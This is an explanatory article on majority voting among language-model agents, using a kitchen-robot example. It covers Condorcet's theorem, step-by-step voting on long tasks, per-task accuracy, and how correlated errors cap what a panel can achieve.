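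*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes the same effect in politics. If three voters each support a Republican for a different one of three offices and Democrats for the other two, they elect three Democrats, a combination that none of them chose. The effect also occurred in a real election. Brams and colleagues examined the votes of 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County on 28 propositions in 1990 and found that none had voted for the winning side on all 28.

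This problem comes from splitting finished plans into parts and counting how many plans contain each part. A vote on whole plans avoids it, because the winner is always a plan that some agent wrote from beginning to end. A vote on one step at a time also avoids it, as long as the agents see the current state of the kitchen before each vote. Once two dishes are on the tray, the agents voting on the third dish can see that the tray is full.

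Step voting has a large advantage on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one correct action, and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability 0.95 completes the task with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If three such agents vote independently on every step, the majority is right with probability 0.99275 by the binomial formula, and the robot completes the task with probability 0.99275²⁰ ≈ 0.86. The gain is smaller if the agents tend to make mistakes on the same steps.

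The same agents do far worse when three of them vote on whole plans. Each plan is right only 36% of the time. If no two faulty plans are alike and the software picks at random when all three plans differ, the panel chooses a correct plan 44% of the time. If all the faulty plans are identical, it does so 29% of the time, which is worse than one agent. A panel of seven would choose a correct plan about 80% of the time if no two faulty plans were alike, but the agents would have to write 140 steps instead of 60.

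### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies step voting to an extremely long task, the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary space and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

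A separate panel of agents voted on each move. Each agent was a separate run of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. It received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replied with the next move and the resulting position. The software kept adding agents until one reply was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were more often wrong and tended to be wrong on the same moves.

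If an agent is right with probability *p* and all wrong replies are the same, the reply that first gets *k* votes ahead is right with the probability that the previous section gave for a margin of *k* votes. For *s* steps in a row, Meyerson and colleagues raise this to the power *s*:

$$P(\text{no errors}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

Suppose an agent makes one mistake in a thousand moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a reply to lead by two votes raises the chance of a perfect solution to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

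The actual run solved the puzzle without a mistake. Most moves needed only the minimum of three votes, though one took 18 rounds. The agents didn't have to be especially capable. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because they expected it to be much cheaper for the whole task than the other commercial models they considered.

The same formulas show why the steps had to be small. When agents vote on longer stretches, two replies count as agreeing only if every move matches, and the number of replies needed to get enough correct ones grows exponentially with the length of the stretch. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time gets a 20-step stretch right about one time in three, but a 1,000-step stretch only about once in 10²² attempts.

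Few robot tasks are as orderly as this puzzle. The prompt already contained a strategy that works, so the agents only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues leave votes on the strategy itself to future work. The agents also knew the exact position of every disk, whereas a kitchen robot has to infer the position of a bowl from a camera image. Each position had one correct next move under the strategy, so the software could count identical replies, and the vote was never split between good alternatives. The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate in advance. Moves also never failed in execution, whereas a robot can drop what it is holding.

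The steps in the puzzle were also about equally easy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) repeated the comparison with Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to change places by sliding and jumping. The agents again received the strategy, and most moves were almost free of errors, but OpenAI's o4-mini got a few wrong more than half the time. Adding votes makes the agents more likely to get such a move wrong, and one wrong move ruins the solution.

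With 11 pieces on each side, voting on every step raised o4-mini's success rate from 14% to 76%. With 12, voting raised it only from 0% to 16%, and with 13 the model failed every time even with voting. The 13-piece puzzle takes 195 moves, far fewer than the million in the Towers of Hanoi, so the task's length was not the obstacle.

Pushkin and Abbé got better results by having the agents look ahead. When the agents disagree about a move, the method asks them for the next eight moves instead of one, starting from both the current position and the one before it. Each plan counts as a vote for its move at the disputed point, and a move wins when it leads by three votes. Writing out the later moves can reveal that the first one leads to trouble. The method raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% with 12 pieces and from 0% to 76% with 13. It runs only when the agents disagree, so it misses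 any mistake they all agree on. A robot using it would also have to predict what the kitchen will look like eight actions later, which is much harder than predicting where a checkers piece will be.

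## What if an agent is usually wrong on some tasks?

Condorcet's theorem requires each agent to be right more than half the time on the question the panel is voting on. Average accuracy above one half across many questions doesn't guarantee this, as o4-mini's trouble with a few checkers moves showed.

What counts is *per-task accuracy*, meaning how often an agent succeeds on one particular task over repeated runs. Suppose the soup robot's agents are separate runs of one base model. For 70% of bowls, a run gives the right answer about the microwave 90% of the time. For the other 30%, perhaps bowls with a thin gold rim that the model tends to overlook, a run is right only 20% of the time. The average is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. As before, the binomial formula at the average competence promises far too much:

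| Runs | Plain bowls | Gold-rimmed bowls | All bowls | Binomial formula at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.6900 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.104 | 0.7116 | 0.771 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.058 | 0.7114 | 0.823 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.033 | 0.7081 | 0.861 |
| Very many | 1 | 0 | 0.7000 | 1 |

Three runs are slightly more accurate than one, five are no more accurate than three, and beyond that accuracy falls towards 0.70. The drop is small enough that a designer might not notice it. The ceiling on accuracy matters more, because seven runs are wrong on 29% of bowls, not the 14% calculated from the formula.

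The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across households. A household that owns only gold-rimmed bowls gets a wrong answer 80% of the time from one run and 97% of the time from a panel of seven.

### Why the gains stop and then reverse

The growth formula from Condorcet's theorem applies to each kind of bowl separately. Adding two runs to a panel of *n* changes the overall accuracy by

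$$\binom{n}{m}\Big[0.7 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 0.09^{\,m} - 0.3 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.16^{\,m}\Big], \qquad m = \frac{n+1}{2}$$

The first term in the brackets is the gain on plain bowls and the second is the loss on gold-rimmed ones. Going from one run to three gains 5.0 percentage points and loses 2.9. Going from three to five gains 1.36 percentage points and loses 1.38. Every later pair of runs loses more than it gains, because powers of 0.09 shrink faster than powers of 0.16.

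Majority votes need the most runs to settle on tasks where the model's accuracy is closest to one half. Here those are the gold-rimmed bowls, at 0.2, so accuracy on them keeps falling after the gains on other tasks have levelled off. With other numbers, overall accuracy can dip first and recover later. If a model is right 85% of the time on 40% of tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.400 with one run, 0.393 with three and 0.394 with five, and then climbs back towards 0.400 as more runs are added.

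### The limit for a very large panel

For two-option questions, the panel's accuracy approaches a limit as the number of runs of one model grows. The limit is the share of tasks on which the model is right more often than wrong, plus half the share on which it is right exactly half the time. It has the same form as the limit in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem, and the proof applies Condorcet's theorem to each task separately.

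This also shows the most that voting can add. On a task where a single run is right with probability *p*, a very large panel raises accuracy by 1 − *p* if *p* is above one half and lowers it by *p* if *p* is below one half. Plain bowls therefore add 7 points to overall accuracy (0.7 × 0.1) and gold-rimmed bowls subtract 6 (0.3 × 0.2), for a net gain of one point. If the model gives nearly the same answer every time on each task, both amounts are close to zero and voting hardly changes anything.

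The proof requires runs to be independent once the task is fixed, which seems to hold. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) compared five sessions in which one small model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. The model's success rate on a given problem varied hardly more between sessions than chance would explain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between Condorcet's two main conditions, that votes are independent and that each is probably right. The same tension arises here, because the designer can describe the task in two ways and neither satisfies both conditions. If the task is fixed in every detail, the runs are independent, but on some tasks they are usually wrong. If we know only that the task is a typical one, each run is probably right, but the runs' errors are correlated, because one mistake suggests that the task is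 hard and that the other runs will fail too.

With more than two options, the correct answer can win a plurality vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common one. On Bay and Yearick's problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, Llama-3.2-1B was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%, because the wrong answers varied. Plurality voting reached that 45% after about 64 attempts and then stopped improving. The correct answer turned up at least once on 88% of the problems, so on almost half of the problems the model produced the correct answer but it lost the vote.

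### How researchers found the pattern

In early 2024, Li and colleagues reported that average accuracy over whole benchmarks generally rose with the number of agents. A month later, in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 each question 400 times and simulated panels of different sizes by drawing from the replies. They found that average accuracy can also rise and then fall as the panel grows, as it did on AVERITEC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check.

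Chen and colleagues explained the curve by splitting the questions by difficulty. They call a question easy if a very large panel would answer it correctly and hard if the panel would answer it incorrectly. Accuracy rose with panel size on the easy questions and fell on the hard ones. For one hard claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so adding votes would make the wrong verdict more likely to win.

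They also derived the best number of runs for a mixture like the one with the bowls. If a share α of the tasks is easy, and a run is right with probability $p_1$ on easy tasks and $p_2$ on hard ones, the best number, up to rounding, is

$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}$$

For the bowls, the formula gives 3.9, which rounds up to four runs. Four runs are exactly as reliable as three if a coin flip breaks ties. The formula applies when the curve rises and then falls. Chen and colleagues' theorem on when this happens was printed with its conditions reversed, but their simulations agree with the growth formula. The predicted best number of runs matched the observed one in all 15 simulated mixtures, with values ranging from 1 to 30. Real tasks have more than two levels of difficulty, so a designer would have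 to estimate the full distribution of difficulty.

Voting can raise a model's average accuracy while making it less accurate on most questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark, comparing a single answer with a vote among 64. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's average from 27.3% to 31.3%, but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 65.7%. The averages rose because a few large gains, of up to 70 points on a single question, outweighed many smaller losses. Both models are weak on this benchmark, so the percentages of questions harmed are weak evidence about current models.

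### Choosing an answer and estimating a number

Some robot decisions call for a number instead of a choice, such as how long to heat the soup. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tests both kinds of decision with 13 open models and panels of up to 30 agents. The terms in its title come from the psychologist Ivan Steiner. In a *disjunctive* task, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the group recognises it. In a *compensatory* task, the group averages its members' estimates in the hope that their errors cancel.

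On five sets of mathematics, science and knowledge questions, going from two agents to 30 raised the accuracy of voting by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the set. On GSM8K, the chance that at least one agent was right rose from 34% for a single agent to 54% for 30, but the vote's accuracy rose by only a small fraction of that. Fortuna and Bertalanič predicted each panel's accuracy from how often the model gave each answer to each question, with an average error of about half a point. This is strong evidence for the account based on per-task accuracy.

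The prompts asked for the answer before the reasoning, which probably made the agents less accurate and their answers more alike. Two models reasoned first anyway, and 30 agents beat a single agent by 7.2 points with one model and 2.8 with the other. Raising the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B made it more likely that some agent found the right answer, but most of the added variety was in wrong answers, and the vote's accuracy stayed the same.

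Averaging estimates has a similar limit. If a model's estimates for the soup centre on four minutes when two would be right, the average of many runs approaches four minutes. In a test on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, this kind of bias on individual questions made up about 87% of the models' squared error (on a logarithmic scale). Averaging even infinitely many runs of one model could therefore remove only about 13%. Some of the reference answers were implausible, but bias still made up 82% of the error after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the suspicious ones.

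### When a weaker agent joins a strong one

So far every agent has had the same accuracy on a given task. If the agents differ, a majority can do worse than its best member even when all are right more than half the time and err independently. Suppose one agent is right with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.6. The majority is right in three kinds of cases:

- All three are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
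- The best agent and exactly one of the others are right, with probability 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
- The best agent is wrong and both others are right, with probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

The total is 0.792, so the robot would do better to ask only the best agent. The two weaker agents correct its mistakes in 3.6% of decisions and overrule its right answers in 14.4%. With four such weaker agents instead of two, the majority is right 78.6% of the time, and it takes 32 of them before the panel beats its best member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if each added member is less competent than the last, the majority's reliability can fall towards one half. The loss comes from weighting every vote equally, and giving the best agent's vote more weight could avoid it.

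Real panels have also scored below their best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič used half of their questions to choose the best panel of five different models and the other half to test it. The panel answered 83.2% of the test questions correctly, and its strongest member answered 86.8%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best one, and attributes the gap to shared mistakes. Unequal accuracy and shared mistakes probably both contributed, but these figures can't show how much each did.

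A panel of different models can still help where one of them is usually wrong, depending on whether its members are wrong on the same tasks. If the soup robot's model is right about gold-rimmed bowls 20% of the time and two other models are right 90% of the time, a majority vote of the three is right 84.6% of the time if their errors are independent. For estimates, a mix of five models from different developers had an error about a quarter lower than its average member's and also beat its best member.

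### Will stronger models make the problem disappear?

Better models should be right more than half the time on more and more tasks, and there is good evidence for this. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that written reasoning cut the share of problems a model usually got wrong (fewer than half of its eight answers correct) from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over five benchmarks and two model sizes. If the soup robot used such a model, the maximum accuracy of a very large panel would be much higher.

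But a single run improves too, so voting can add less accuracy. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on 95% of tasks and 20% of the time on the remaining 5%. A single run is then right 95.05% of the time, a majority vote of three runs 95.5%, and a very large panel 95.0%, slightly less than a single run. In a test on legal documents, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that a vote of three raised or lowered the accuracy of recent models by at most about one percentage point.

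A model with higher average accuracy can make a worse panel. A model that is always right on 70% of tasks and always wrong on the rest stays at 70% accuracy however many times it votes. A model that is right 65% of the time on every task reaches 72% with three runs and 80% with seven. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) reports an observed case in which the model with the lower single-run accuracy was more accurate after voting.

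The tasks on which an agent's accuracy stays below one half probably fall into a few kinds. In some, the evidence is misleading, as when the detection program labels a metal bowl as plastic. A stronger reasoner may make this kind of mistake even more consistently, because it draws the natural conclusion from a false description. Other tasks, such as loading the washing machine in Artificial Analysis's tests, demand physical skill the models lack, though a model that fails at them might still vote for the right plan.

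Unanimity is a poor guide to which tasks these are. If every bowl had a competence of 0.69, a unanimous vote of three would be right 92% of the time. In the mixture with gold-rimmed bowls, it is right only 77% of the time, because the runs also agree on their usual mistake. Bahuguna measured lower accuracy on the questions where the 64 answers agreed most. The winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and only 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B did better on the questions where its answers agreed least.

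## What do shared errors do to a majority vote?

Runs of one model tend to fail on the same tasks, as the gold-rimmed bowls showed, and agents on different base models can share mistakes too. Working out how much these shared errors reduce a panel's accuracy requires separating two meanings of "independent".

### Separate runs that fail on the same tasks

Two agents are independent *outright* if learning that one was right would not change an observer's estimate of how likely the other is to be right, when the observer knows only that the task is a typical one. They are *conditionally independent* given the task if the same is true for an observer who knows the full task, including the prompt and the scene description. Two runs of one model are usually independent only in the second sense.

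How strongly their errors are correlated depends on how much per-task accuracy varies. Let *A* be the model's accuracy on a randomly chosen task and *p* its average over all tasks. Given the task, two runs are both right with probability *A*². The average of *A*² exceeds *p*² by exactly the variance of *A*, so the error correlation between two runs is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{p(1-p)}$$

It is 0 if the model is equally accurate on every task, and 1 if the model is always right on some tasks and always wrong on the rest. For the mixture of plain and gold-rimmed bowls, it is 0.48.

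According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes can be dependent even when the voters don't influence one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to communicate. The advisers may still all be wrong together because they read the same misleading bank balance sheets or relied on the same faulty theory. Even weather that gives them all a headache would link their errors. The remedy in theory comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who argued that correlated events that don't affect one another have common causes, and that the correlation disappears when those causes are held fixed.

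LLM agents' errors can have many common causes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists shared training data, shared biases from alignment training and cues in the prompt. The soup robot's agents also rely on the same camera, detection program and line of text.

A common cause can correlate the agents' errors without misleading them. In their handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that one of the two answers is often easier to recognise than the other. Suppose half the bowls are metal and half plastic, and each agent is right about 95% of the metal ones and 65% of the plastic ones. Average competence is 0.8 and the error correlation is 0.14. A majority of three is right 85.6% of the time, compared with 89.6% if errors were independent. But the agents are right more than half the time on both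 materials, so a very large panel is still almost always right. This kind of dependence only slows the gain from adding agents, without the limit on accuracy that the gold-rimmed bowls impose.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Count each agent's vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of these numbers is the panel's *vote share*, and the majority is right when the share exceeds one half. A single vote has variance *p*(1 − *p*). Two votes with error correlation *r* have covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). The sum of *n* votes contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, and dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share:

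$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{share}) = \frac{p(1-p)\,\big(1+(n-1)r\big)}{n}$$

Independent votes would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes whose share would vary as much as the panel's:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

| Error correlation *r* | 3 agents | 5 agents | 20 agents | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
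| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

The limit is 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.3, the vote share of 20 agents varies about as much as that of three independent ones. If the agents are equally competent but some pairs are more correlated than others, *r* is the average correlation over all pairs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) traces the formula to portfolio theory, where buying more stocks cannot remove a risk that all of them share.

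The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how often it exceeds one half, so looking it up in the binomial table doesn't give the panel's accuracy. In the example with metal and plastic bowls, the effective number can never exceed 7.1. Seven independent votes with a competence of 0.8 would be right 96.7% of the time, but as the actual panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100%. Its vote share settles near 0.95 for metal bowls and near 0.65 for plastic ones. The gap between those two values adds to the variance, even though the majority is right for both kinds of bowl.

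### When every agent holds the same false belief

In the simplest model where a panel's accuracy has a ceiling, all agents share one false belief on some tasks. Suppose that on 10% of tasks every agent votes for the same wrong answer, perhaps because they all believe that a certain kind of bowl is microwave-safe. On the other 90%, each agent is independently right with probability 0.8. A single agent is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A panel of *n* agents is right with probability 0.9 times the binomial formula's value for a competence of 0.8, so its accuracy cannot exceed 0.9 however large *n* is.

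| Agents | Majority right | Majority right if independent at 0.72 | All agents wrong | Unanimous answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.806 | 0.809 | 0.107 | 0.811 |
| 5 | 0.848 | 0.862 | 0.100 | 0.746 |
| 7 | 0.870 | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.654 |
| Very many | 0.900 | 1 | 0.100 | 0 |

With three agents, the false belief hardly changes the majority's accuracy. The panel is right 80.6% of the time, and a majority of independent agents with the same competence would be right 80.9% of the time. A designer who tested only the accuracy of three agents could conclude that they were independent and expect a large panel to approach 100%, when it can't pass 90%. The *all-wrong rate*, the share of tasks on which every agent is wrong, makes the dependence clear even with three agents. It is 10.7%, while independence predicts 2.2%.

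The last column shows that unanimity becomes weaker evidence as the panel grows. Seven agents who are each right 80% of the time rarely all agree, so when they do, the shared belief is a likely explanation. In a panel of five, a unanimous answer is right 75% of the time, but a 4–1 majority is right 98% of the time, because one dissenting vote rules out the shared belief. Real agents are unlikely to share a belief so perfectly that one dissenting vote would rule it out.

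In this model, the best way to improve a panel depends on its size, because the shared false belief causes a larger share of the errors in a larger panel. With five agents, raising each agent's accuracy on the unaffected tasks from 80% to 90% raises the panel's accuracy from 84.8% to 89.2%, and halving the frequency of the false belief instead raises it to 89.5%. With 15 agents, the first change raises the panel's accuracy only to 90.0%, while the second raises it to 94.6%.

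### When some tasks are harder for everyone

Most tasks probably don't divide so neatly into those that fool every agent and those that fool none in particular. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, use a model in which difficulty varies smoothly. On each task, agent *j* has a hidden score

$$Z_j = \sqrt{\rho}\,U + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\xi_j$$

Both *U* and $\xi_j$ are draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. All agents share *U*, which represents how easy the task is, and each agent has its own $\xi_j$. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the *latent correlation* between two agents' scores. An agent is wrong when its score falls below a threshold, which is set so that this happens with overall probability 1 − *p*. The threshold is Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard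 normal draw falls below *x*. For a competence of 0.8, the threshold is −0.84.

Once *U* is known, the agents err independently, and Condorcet's reasoning applies to that level of difficulty. Each agent is wrong more than half the time when √ρ *U* lies below the threshold. A very large panel is then almost certainly wrong, and otherwise it is almost certainly right. Its error rate is therefore the probability of drawing such a *U*:

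$$\text{error floor} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

With a competence of 0.8 and a latent correlation of 0.5, the fraction is −0.84/0.707 = −1.19. A standard normal draw falls below −1.19 with probability 0.117, so the panel can be right at most 88.3% of the time. Three agents reach 83.9% and five reach 85.3%, which is already almost two thirds of the possible gain over one agent. The ceiling depends on both numbers:

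| Latent correlation | Ceiling at competence 0.8 | Ceiling at competence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.970 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.883 | 0.965 |
| 0.8 | 0.827 | 0.924 |

Turkmen and colleagues prove that when both answers are equally likely beforehand, no rule for combining the votes can get below this floor. Majority voting already reaches it, so improving the result would take less correlated errors or more accurate agents, not a different voting rule.

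The latent correlation is higher than the correlation a designer gets by marking each answer 1 or 0 and comparing two agents. With a competence of 0.8, a latent correlation of 0.5 produces an error correlation of only 0.29. Putting 0.29 into the formula by mistake gives a ceiling of 94% instead of 88%, which halves the apparent error floor. Chen reports that an earlier version of the paper's own analysis contained this mistake, and that the models therefore seemed to all fail together 32 times as often as the Gaussian model predicted. With the right correlation, the factor was about 2.5.

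### Why comparing agents two at a time is not enough

Every formula so far uses either a single correlation or a specific model of how errors arise. Without such a model, even complete knowledge of every pair of agents leaves the majority's accuracy open. Suppose two panels of three agents each attempt ten tasks:

| Task | Agents wrong in panel A | Agents wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
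| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | none | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | none | none |

In both panels, every agent is right on eight of the ten tasks, and every pair of agents is wrong together on exactly one. The error correlation is 0.375 for each pair, and the effective number of votes is 1.7. Yet the majority is right on nine tasks in panel B and only seven in panel A, which is fewer than any single agent.

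A majority vote among three agents fails a task once two agents are wrong, and a third error doesn't change the result. Panel B therefore loses only one task, because all its joint failures fall on that task, while Panel A loses three because its joint failures are spread across them.

The all-wrong rate ranks the panels in the opposite order, at zero for panel A and 10% for panel B. Chen states that if all agents are wrong on a share β of tasks, no vote or other method of selecting among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. A perfect verifier could therefore get all ten tasks right with panel A, but only nine with panel B. So panel B is better for voting and panel A is better for verification, which comparing agents in pairs could not have shown.

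Chen proves that for three or more agents, the pairwise figures do not in general determine the all-wrong rate. The proof uses three agents that are each right half the time and whose errors are uncorrelated in every pair. Their all-wrong rate can be zero or one quarter. This is a classical fact about joint distributions, and Chen does not claim it is new, but it undermines the common practice of judging a panel by its average pairwise correlation.

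The gap between the two models' all-wrong rates widens as the panel grows. For example, a competence of 0.8 and an error correlation of 0.29 fit both the Gaussian model with a latent correlation of 0.5 and a model in which all agents share a false belief on 6.9% of tasks and are each right 85.9% of the time on the rest. For two agents, the models give the same probabilities. For five, all the agents are wrong on 2.4% of tasks in the Gaussian model and 6.9% with the shared belief. In a very large panel, this rate falls to zero in the Gaussian model but stays at 6.9% with the shared belief. The majority is nevertheless more accurate with the shared belief, with a ceiling of 93.1% compared with 88.3%, because the Gaussian model has more tasks on which most agents, but not all, are wrong.

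### How much correlation a majority can bear

Krishna Ladha gave a partial answer in 1992. According to the summary in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016), a very large majority is still almost always right if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Ladha also gave a limit on the correlation below which a group of a given size beats a single member.

The variance formula shows why such limits exist. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality says that if the vote share has mean *p* above one half and variance *V*, the majority fails with probability at most

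$$\frac{V}{V+\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

If the average correlation shrinks to zero as the panel grows, so does *V*, and the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1. If the correlation stays fixed, a very large panel is guaranteed to beat one agent as long as *r* is below (1 − 1/(2*p*))². That threshold is 0.14 for a competence of 0.8 and 0.028 for a competence of 0.6.

A majority can beat a single agent even when the correlation exceeds the guarantee's limit. In the example with the shared false belief, the majority does so at every odd size above one, although the correlation is 0.29, about three times the limit of 0.093 for a competence of 0.72. But majorities can fail when the correlation is high, as in panel A, where it is 0.375. For a panel of seven or fewer with a competence of 0.8, the inequality guarantees an improvement only if the correlation is negative, so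 it is of little use to the designer of a small panel.

Whether the average correlation shrinks as voters are added depends on where the new voters come from. Pivato extends the convergence result to plurality votes and many other rules, and shows that its condition can hold for people who influence one another through a social network, as long as the network is not too richly connected. In a large electorate, most pairs of voters may have little to do with each other. But every pair of runs of one base model has the same correlation, so adding runs does not lower the average. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred runs amount to about two effective votes. Five runs of each of 20 base models, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, would amount to about 33. Assuming no correlation between groups is optimistic, because agents on different base models still read the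 same line of text.

In 1993 Ladha studied interchangeable voters, the case closest to repeated runs of one model. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that such voters behave as if chance first drew one accuracy for all of them and they then voted independently with that accuracy. For runs of one model, this shared accuracy is the model's accuracy on the given task. The majority's chance of being right is then no longer guaranteed to approach 1 as the number of voters grows.

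Dietrich and Spiekermann credit Ladha's papers with some of the most systematic work on dependent votes, but object that this literature doesn't make clear where the dependence comes from. An institution can't work out what to change from a correlation coefficient alone. They instead start with the causes and draw them as a network, with arrows from the shared evidence and other influences to each vote. This approach seems more useful for a robot, because an error correlation of 0.3 might come from a blurred camera image or from a gap in the base model's training, and a second camera would help only with the blurred image.

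### When dependence helps

A majority vote can be right more often than it would be with independent agents. If three agents are each wrong on a different fifth of the tasks, no two are ever wrong together, and the majority is always right. Their error correlation is −0.25, and the formula gives them six effective votes. Three independent agents with the same competence of 0.8 would be right 89.6% of the time. Even panel B does slightly better than that, at 90%, although its errors are positively correlated.

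Dependence that harms a majority vote can sometimes help a different voting rule. In panel A, either all three agents are right, or two agree on a wrong answer and the third is right. A robot that followed unanimous votes and otherwise sided with the lone dissenter would get all ten tasks right, compared with seven for the majority. Pivato notes that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman found in 1984 that such counterintuitive rules can beat a majority under certain patterns of correlation. Turkmen and colleagues similarly point out that correlated errors can carry information about the right answer, which a rule designed for the pattern can use. A rule designed for the wrong pattern can do badly, and this one would get only six tasks right in panel B.

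On tasks where agents are usually wrong, positive correlation between their votes can make the majority more accurate. Three independent agents with a competence of 0.4 have a correct majority 35.2% of the time, while three that always gave the same answer would be right 40% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls negative correlation between voters a rare but interesting possibility. The variance of the vote share can't be negative, so the average correlation in a panel of *n* agents can't be lower than −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.5 for three agents and about −0.05 for 20. Separate runs of one model on the same prompt can't produce negative correlation, because their error correlation is a variance divided by a positive number. To get agents whose mistakes offset one another, a designer has to change something between them, such as the base model, the prompt or the camera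 that supplies the scene.

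## How often do language models make the same mistakes?

In tests, giving each agent a different base model makes their mistakes less alike, but much less so than you would expect from the number of models. Errors from two runs of the same model usually have a correlation of 0.8 or more. For two different models, the correlation is mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and it makes little difference whether the same company built both.

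### An early test on financial news

*Examining Independence in Ensemble Sentiment Analysis* (Lefort, Benhamou and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of Condorcet's theorem on language models. The models labelled Bloomberg headlines as positive, negative or indecisive for the stock market. After extra training for the task, GPT-3.5 and two much smaller models, FinBERT and DistilRoBERTa, reached F-scores of 0.49 to 0.51. The F-score measures accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms, and guessing would give 0.33. A vote among the three scored the same as GPT-3.5 alone. Adding GPT-4 and the versions without extra training to the vote raised the score by 0.01.

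Lefort and colleagues argued that independence must have failed because the theorem's other conditions held, but they did not measure any correlation. Simple arithmetic supports their argument, since a vote among three independent agents that are each right half the time, with their errors split evenly between two wrong labels, would be right about 56% of the time. They also took the result as a sign that GPT models reason poorly about finance. That doesn't follow, because the labels depended on how markets moved afterwards. When good news comes before a fall in prices, every model that reads the headline sensibly is wrong.

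*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compares trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96. The three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent. Market forecasts are probably an extreme case, because when an unforeseeable event makes one model's call wrong, every model that made the same call is wrong too.

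### Wrong answers tend to coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

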